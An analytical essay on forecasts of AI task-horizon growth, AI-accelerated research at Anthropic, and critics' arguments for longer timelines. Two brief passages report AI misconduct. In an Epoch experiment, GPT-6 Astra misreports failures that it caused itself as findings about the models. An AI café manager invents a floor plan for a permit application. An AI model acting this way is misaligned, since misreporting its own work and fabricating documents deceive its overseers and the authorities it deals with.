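At the current pace, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect the one-month horizon and would delay the one-year horizon by only four months. The faster growth since 2024 also casts doubt on the model's central claim, because it came without a matching increase in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out one route to faster growth, because it assumes that compute, rather than the work of human or AI researchers, limits progress in algorithms.

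### Why horizons might outgrow an exponential

Kwa and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, meaning that it could complete tasks of any length, though not tasks of every difficulty. Because an exponential curve is finite at every date, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially if such a system ever arrives.

The argument leaves open when this would happen. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reached ten years and only then grow faster than exponentially. An infinite horizon would also be hard to reach. An agent with even a small constant risk of ruining its work in each hour has a finite horizon, so it would need to become very good at noticing and repairing its own mistakes.

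Another argument is that very long tasks require few skills beyond those needed for moderately long ones. Greenblatt thinks people use the same skills for a project of several years as for one of a few months, but need more skills for several months' work than for a day's or a week's. On this view, an AI that mastered tasks of a few months could soon do much longer ones. Greenblatt expected AI to reach the point where longer tasks require few new skills later than people do. He gave only a 10 to 15% chance that superexponential growth would at least halve the average doubling time before the 80% horizon reached one month. According to Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave about 35%.

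Cotra gives a related reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but people routinely divide a month-long software project, and they nearly always should divide one that takes several years. If all long projects were collections of shorter tasks, AIs that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and records than human teams do.

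"Consistently" is an important condition. A six-month project is about 13 blocks of 80 hours. If an agent completes each block with 95% probability and nobody corrects its failures, it has a 51% chance of completing them all. At 50% per block, the chance is about one in 8,000. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about an hour, so this route to very long projects depends on much greater reliability or on good checks between blocks.

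### How one parameter moves a forecast by decades

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, includes this possibility in its forecasting model through a parameter that sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. A value of 1 gives exponential growth, a lower value gives superexponential growth, and a higher value gives slower growth. Kwa has pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the model's date for the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. One of the model's developers replied that high enough values can delay the date without limit, and that exponential growth gives 2035 when the other parameters are set to that developer's values.

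A simplified calculation shows why the parameter matters so much. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T · (1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

months. When d is below 1, this total never exceeds T/(1 − d), so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. With T at 3.6 months and d at 0.9, that happens after three years. These are the dates for shorter horizons, again starting from Opus 4.6.

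| Time for each doubling | One month | One year | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | February 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| The same | April 2027 | May 2028 | June 2030 |
| 10% more than the last | June 2027 | March 2029 | late 2034 |

The choice shifts the one-month date by only four months but the 125-year date by more than six years. Moss found that several growth curves fit METR's data about equally well, so the value depends largely on the forecaster's judgment. Anyone who quotes a date for very long horizons should therefore state this assumption.

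### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could also shorten doubling times by helping to build its successors. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

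METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks on the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free for the work.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives a ratio of 1.4. METR thinks this could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

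*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted material, so readers know which conclusions those are. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, according to METR.

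Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could explain the scores of public models, but not once Anthropic's internal models are included. A faster rate would keep shortening the time to every later milestone, rather than lengthening horizons only once as a jump would.

METR's own time horizons do not clearly show the same acceleration. Horizons were already doubling every three or four months in 2024 and 2025, so twice that pace would mean a doubling time of less than two months, but Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months. The two results may still be compatible, because the horizon trend covers public models from several companies and one average rate can hide a change in the last year.

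Research also sped up at shorter horizons than some forecasters expected. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that doubling companies' pace of research and development would take AI with roughly a six-month horizon. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months after Opus 4.6, they reached about 56 hours by October 2026, which fits Kwa and colleagues' forecast.

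### Whether the speedup will compound

Cotra explains that doubling the overall pace of progress requires a much larger increase in research labor. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the additional progress must come from algorithms, which would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup comes from AI. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labor and compute matter equally, labor must increase by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra guesses that the current increase in labor is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

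These figures are sensitive to the weight assigned to labor. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labor a weight of two thirds instead of half. With that weight, the required increase is only about three- to fivefold, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

The speedup would compound if each improvement in AI added enough research labor to make the next one come faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's finding strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, and calls such runaway progress far from inevitable. A twofold speedup without a compute bottleneck contradicts the strongest claims that compute limits research, but compute could still become the limit later.

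The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labor gives a rough condition for compounding on a fixed supply of compute. Suppose research labor grows in proportion to A^k and labor has weight α. Progress then accelerates only if

(λ/β) · α · k > 1

With the estimates for OpenAI, k must be above about 1.6, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must roughly triple effective research labor. If doubled efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, each one must also become about 1.5 times as productive. Nobody has published a measurement of k.

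The AI Futures Project now expects rapid compounding. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

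The scenario thus greatly overestimated how fast time horizons would grow and, if METR is right, slightly underestimated AI's effect on research. That is a reason to doubt any fixed conversion from time horizons into research speed, including one that produces a late date.

### What would favor each path

New horizon measurements will distinguish these paths only slowly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon a year after Opus 4.6 will be 1.4 times what steady growth would give, a difference well within METR's usual margin of error. After two years the ratio will be 14, but the horizon on the faster path will then be about eight working years, and no one has test tasks that long.

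Data on compute could help sooner. If reinforcement learning caused a temporary boost, growth should slow at all the leading companies as it takes up a large share of their training compute, even if total compute keeps growing as before. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, horizon growth should slow roughly in proportion to the growth of total compute. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after compute growth had clearly slowed, that would be strong evidence against their model.

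If AI is driving the acceleration, companies with the strongest internal models should pull ahead. METR's lower estimate for all developers together fits this prediction, as does Google's report that its research process has not accelerated significantly. Part of this pattern could also come from some companies tuning their models to benchmarks more than others. METR could test the prediction better by repeating its assessment of Anthropic in late 2027 with the same index and baseline period. If the speedup were still about twofold, that would suggest a lasting but one-time change of pace, whereas a rise to three- or fourfold without faster growth in compute would suggest that the speedup is compounding.

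## How forecasters with long timelines read the same data

Forecasters can accept METR's chart, expect a one-month horizon by 2028 and still think AI won't take over most paid work until the mid-2030s or much later. They expect further obstacles between benchmark performance and automating most work, such as messier tasks, the need for higher reliability and slow adoption. Some of these obstacles only add a fixed number of doublings to the forecast, while others would make longer horizons largely irrelevant.

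### Why people still do ten-minute tasks

In 2025, when the best agents had horizons of about an hour, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (artificial general intelligence) why AI had not automated the many jobs made up of much shorter tasks. Ho found only weak evidence that people were simply underusing AI. In one survey, 58% of those who had never deliberately used AI at work said it was not helpful, required or used in their job, and only 14% said they did not understand how to use it.

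Ho thinks the main reason is that horizons differ enormously between fields. Tamay Besiroglu had illustrated this with chess. A similar analysis would have given the chess computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although the conversion from chess ratings to human time was speculative. Ho also points out that horizons are far shorter when work has to be highly reliable.

Ho's other explanation is that real tasks depend on context. Ho looked through emails received over the previous year and asked what an AI would have needed to answer them. For one about a possible job, it would have needed to know whether Ho wanted the job and when Ho was free, and for another about a project, what two people had said in an earlier conversation. Giving AI this information might mean recording much of people's working lives, which would raise privacy problems. Because tasks depend on context,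 Ho also rejects the idea that an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the economy. Someone would still have to split the work, give each piece its context and find out which piece had caused a failure.

The 2025 essay gave no dates for automation, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) gave some, based on three tasks from Ho's own work.

| Task | What agents managed | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
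|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | A draft that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish a finished article on two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | mid-2028 |

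Ho used METR's trend for the website, which would take a person several days, but found no trend to extrapolate for the article. Publishing takes Ho only about two hours, but it requires an agent to operate a computer through its screen, and horizons for that kind of work are far shorter. Ho assumes that those horizons grow as fast as METR's, which keeps the gap between them constant.

Even if AI succeeded at all three tasks, Ho would still have a job, because people would move on to whatever AI still did badly. If AI became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, for example, they would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects AI to do large parts of the job between 2027 and 2029, and the job to last "a handful more years" after that. The job would then end sometime in the early or mid-2030s, which is a fairly short timeline compared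 with those of other critics.

Epoch AI has since extended the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee's work. They count this as failure because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models. But Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

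So far this fits Ho's account, in which AI takes over one task at a time and people move to the remaining ones. Ho would be wrong if agents mastered the three tasks and Epoch could then replace a researcher almost immediately. The forecast would also be wrong, because it overestimated progress, if agents still could not publish an article in 2030.

### Newman's sum of delays

In 2025, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, reached a later date by adding delays to METR's projection. METR's original study projected that in about five years, agents would complete half of all month-long software tasks. Newman required an 80% success rate instead, which made horizons five times shorter, and measured tasks by how long they take experienced staff, which made horizons about ten times shorter again. Making up that factor of 50 takes 5.6 doublings, or about 40 months at seven months per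 doubling, which moved the forecast to about 2033. Newman added several more years for messy tasks and for work outside software, for a total of at least ten years until AI matched people across a broad range of work.

Newman stated each step of the calculation, so it is easy to update. Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, which is 9.4 doublings short of one month after applying the same factor of 50. Agents would reach that level in August 2031 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in December 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. The tenfold correction may be too large, since the advantage of experienced staff probably shrinks on long tasks. If it were only twofold, the date would come 16 months earlier at the slow rate and 8 months earlier at the fast rate.

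Newman originally planned to conclude that AGI almost certainly could not arrive within five years. But METR's first results for o3, which came out while Newman was writing, supported a faster trend, and Newman acknowledged that AI might be able to complete month-long software tasks by 2027.

The argument for a date after 2035 now depends mostly on its last step, in which Newman added years for messy work and other fields. Nobody has measured how many years to add. The argument would fail if AI succeeded in other fields within a year or two of succeeding in software. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is evidence for such a short gap, although the index's freelance projects involved no contact with the client.

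### A constant gap and a growing one

The defenders' simplest reply to both Ho and Newman is that a constant gap only delays automation. Suppose that everyday work must reach a horizon of 167 hours, and that the benchmark-to-work ratio R is 30, slightly below the ratios that Naam calculated for OpenAI's and Google's own models. Benchmark horizons double every D months, and the ratio itself doubles every G months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the number of months until agents reach a one-month horizon on everyday work is

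log₂(167·R/12) / (1/D − 1/G)

The numerator is the number of doublings required. With R at 30, agents start with a horizon of 24 minutes on everyday work and need 8.7 doublings, 4.9 of them because of the ratio. If the ratio is constant, 1/G is zero and the gap delays the forecast by about 34 months at the slow rate or 18 months at the fast one. The dates below assume the ratio grows.

| Change in the ratio | Benchmark doubling every 7 months | Benchmark doubling every 3.6 months |
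|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30 | March 2031 | September 2028 |
| Doubles every 24 months | April 2033 | March 2029 |
| Doubles every 12 months | April 2038 | November 2029 |
| Doubles every 8 months | 2066 | November 2030 |
| Doubles every 4 months | never | 2052 |

To forecast a date several decades away, the ratio must therefore grow almost as fast as the benchmark horizon. Doubling every eight months is enough at the slow rate, but at the fast rate, which METR's latest measurements support, the ratio would have to double about every four months, rising from 30 to 240 within a year. That increase should be visible even if each measurement were wrong by a factor of two, so companies could refute this version of the long timeline by publishing comparable success rates in late 2027. The "never" in the table implies that agents are getting worse at everyday work, which nobody reports.

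OpenAI's records do not yet establish how fast task horizons are growing internally, since they fit doubling times from 3.6 to 19 months. Starting from a 24-minute horizon, the shorter doubling time leads to a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the longer one in late 2039.

The ratio also depends on the kind of work a forecaster considers. Ryan Greenblatt had expected horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raises the estimate to about 20 times and considers more than 100 plausible. At 20 times, an agent with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a 240-hour horizon on these tasks, which is longer than a working month.

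Models do much worse on messy, month-long work. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes AA-Briefcase, a new benchmark that gives models about a month of work in areas such as product management, with thousands of disorganized files and conflicting demands. The best model, a version of Claude Fable, fully completed a task about 3% of the time. If the curve relating success to task length has a typical slope of 0.6, that corresponds to a 50% horizon of about three hours. However, this estimate extends the curve far from the data, and the 3% score gives no credit for nearly complete tasks.

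Wiblin thinks agents have gone from failing catastrophically at messy work to failing in ordinary ways. He thinks one of the most important open questions in forecasting is whether they are improving as fast on messy work as on clean tasks.

### Reliability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute how quickly AI capability turns into economic change, and they do not base their forecast on a ratio. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Narayanan told a machine learning conference in July 2026 that AI could be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, so the two are not predicting that AI will have little effect.

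In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a technology from the products people build with it and from the spread of those products. In programming, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is a product. Individuals make simple apps with it during early adoption, and much later society may adapt to software made for each person. A task horizon measures progress in invention, and Narayanan argues that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful.

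Reliability is one obstacle between the stages. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Another obstacle is that developers often discover faults only after people start using a product. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers needed field trials to collect data for each new version. In one incident, Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot at night and honked at one another. A product that needs ten rounds of field use and correction, each lasting a year, will take ten years however long the model's horizon is.

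Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software engineering, where agents are most capable and regulation is light. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) rejects the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once its capabilities pass some threshold. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan added that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. The benefit to users remains unclear.

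People with shorter timelines reply that adoption can be very fast when a product is good enough. Wiblin reports that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% in the six months after coding agents took off in December 2025, even though the world's supply of computing power was tripling every year. Demand must have grown even faster. The price rise shows that companies are buying AI quickly, but not that they have reorganized to work with fewer people.

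A clear counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would be a large software company that dismissed most of its engineers soon after adopting a better model and kept improving its products for several years. A single year in which engineers kept their jobs is weaker evidence for their claim, since companies may need longer to reorganize. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities do. They have founded a research organization to study such bottlenecks, whose work could help test the claim in other industries.

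### Jobs that are not bundles of tasks

Every date in the table above assumes that a job is a collection of tasks, and that an agent that can do long enough tasks could do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this assumption. They describe software development and much other office work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result. AI speeds up the middle layer, but they do not expect better capabilities alone to automate the other two.

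Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks would not cause a sudden break in most office jobs. AI would do anything that people understood well enough to specify, and people would do the "interstitial tasks", such as working out what needs doing next. He expects people to keep this work because of the danger of "unknown unknowns" (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*). On this view, no benchmark-to-work ratio can convert a task horizon into a date for automation. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes the related economic argument that many jobs survive because firms buy bundles of work rather than isolated tasks.

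Even if the argument is right, it does not rule out enormous economic change. Suppose interstitial work takes up a share s of a person's time and AI does everything else instantly and at no cost. Each person could then produce up to 1/s times as much as before. If s is a half, output per person can at most double, but if s is a fifth, it can rise fivefold. Nobody has measured s, but a fivefold rise throughout the economy would be transformative even if everybody kept a job. The argument is therefore much stronger against mass unemployment than against rapid growth.

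The blogger theahura replies in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can learn everything people do. The blogger sees no reason why it could not, including managing other AIs, because companies can pay people for recordings of their work and train models on them. This is a plausible way to automate routine coordination, but it is less convincing for decisions that nobody has faced before. Narayanan's argument is also partly about what people will be willing to hand over to AI, regardless of what it can do.

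The growth of task horizons raises a harder problem for Narayanan. When agents could only do one-hour tasks, a person had to decide how the parts of a week-long project fit together. An agent that completes the whole project makes those decisions itself, so work that was interstitial becomes part of a task. If people call work interstitial only until AI can do it, the claim that people will keep the interstitial work is true by definition. Narayanan could avoid this by naming duties in advance, such as choosing a team's next project or approving a release, and predicting how much time people will spend on them in 2030.

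Businesses run by AI provide a direct test. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm, set up by Andon Labs, where an AI manager called Mona supervises two baristas, orders supplies and deals with the authorities. Mona arranged electricity and internet, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs although the café cannot cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the loss alone proves little. Wiblin would see profitable AI-run shops as a major sign that AI could do entire jobs. They would be equally strong evidence against Narayanan's view of what must stay with people.

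### Whether AI has to automate everything

Defenders of short timelines also argue that AI could change the economy before it masters most jobs. It may only need to automate AI research, after which improved systems could learn the remaining work. One reader of a Redwood Research post on timelines suggested that an 80% horizon of a month or less might already speed up AI research enormously. Automating AI research first would avoid many of the delays Newman adds up, because research at an AI company is largely software work and its staff adopt new tools quickly.

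Forecasters disagree widely about the horizon that transformative automation would require. In the discussion of *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, one participant expects AI to automate AI research by the end of 2028 and to surpass people at more than 95% of today's intellectual work by the end of 2029. Another thinks that even a one-year horizon at 50% success is very unlikely to be enough to automate AI research. But a higher requirement doesn't necessarily mean a very distant date. With a constant ratio of 30, agents would reach a one-year horizon on everyday work in April 2033 at the slow rate, or October 2029 at the fast one.

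Wiblin gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible, each concerning a step in this argument. Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people. Current models may lack some crucial ability, such as original insight or learning from few examples. Training on tasks that a program can check may do little to improve AI at work that can't be checked this way. Finally, a shortage of computing power may prevent automated research from going much faster. Wiblin thinks these uncertainties explain most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in 2028 and those who expect it in 15 to 25 years.

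As of July 2026, Wiblin found fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but also saw a real chance of slower progress until the mid-2030s. Coding skill alone does not narrow that range much, because people at AI companies spend less and less of their time on coding as agents take it over. An AI company that ran for months without human researchers and improved its models several times faster than before would remove most of Wiblin's reasons for a long timeline. If a company automated its research and progress barely changed, the shortage of computing power would seem to be the reason.

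Narayanan also treats this as the main exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he writes that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself, but he expects no laboratory milestone to put everybody out of work suddenly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. They could be right about hospitals and courts even if they were wrong about AI laboratories. But this also means that a sudden acceleration in AI research would not refute their view unless rapid change in other industries followed.

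### Changing the explanation after each advance

Critics have sometimes named a new obstacle after AI overcame the last one they named. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that agents would need another decade to work properly, but two months later he described them as powerful tools that were transforming programming. Wiblin notes that agents became useful without any visible progress on continual learning or the other abilities that skeptics had said they lacked. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted many of the interviews that popularized those objections, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

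Forecasters can reasonably change a date in response to evidence, but they are open to criticism if they keep the date and change only the reason for it. This criticism applies less to Ho and Newman because new results can change the numbers in their forecasts. The same standard applies to forecasters with short timelines. The *AI 2027* group, whose horizon forecast proved much too fast, now bases its early dates partly on the speed of AI research instead.

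Narayanan and Kapoor are in a more difficult position, because they designed their framework not to depend on how good the latest model is. In their guide, they wrote that readers drawn to the framework by disappointment with GPT-5 might have misunderstood it. This is consistent, since the quality of one model should neither confirm nor refute a theory about adoption. It also means that no result on METR's suite, at any horizon, could count against them. Evidence would have to come from employment, productivity and the time companies need to reorganize, all of which take years to measure. They accept that parts of the framework may eventually need revision, but only beyond the period anyone can usefully predict.
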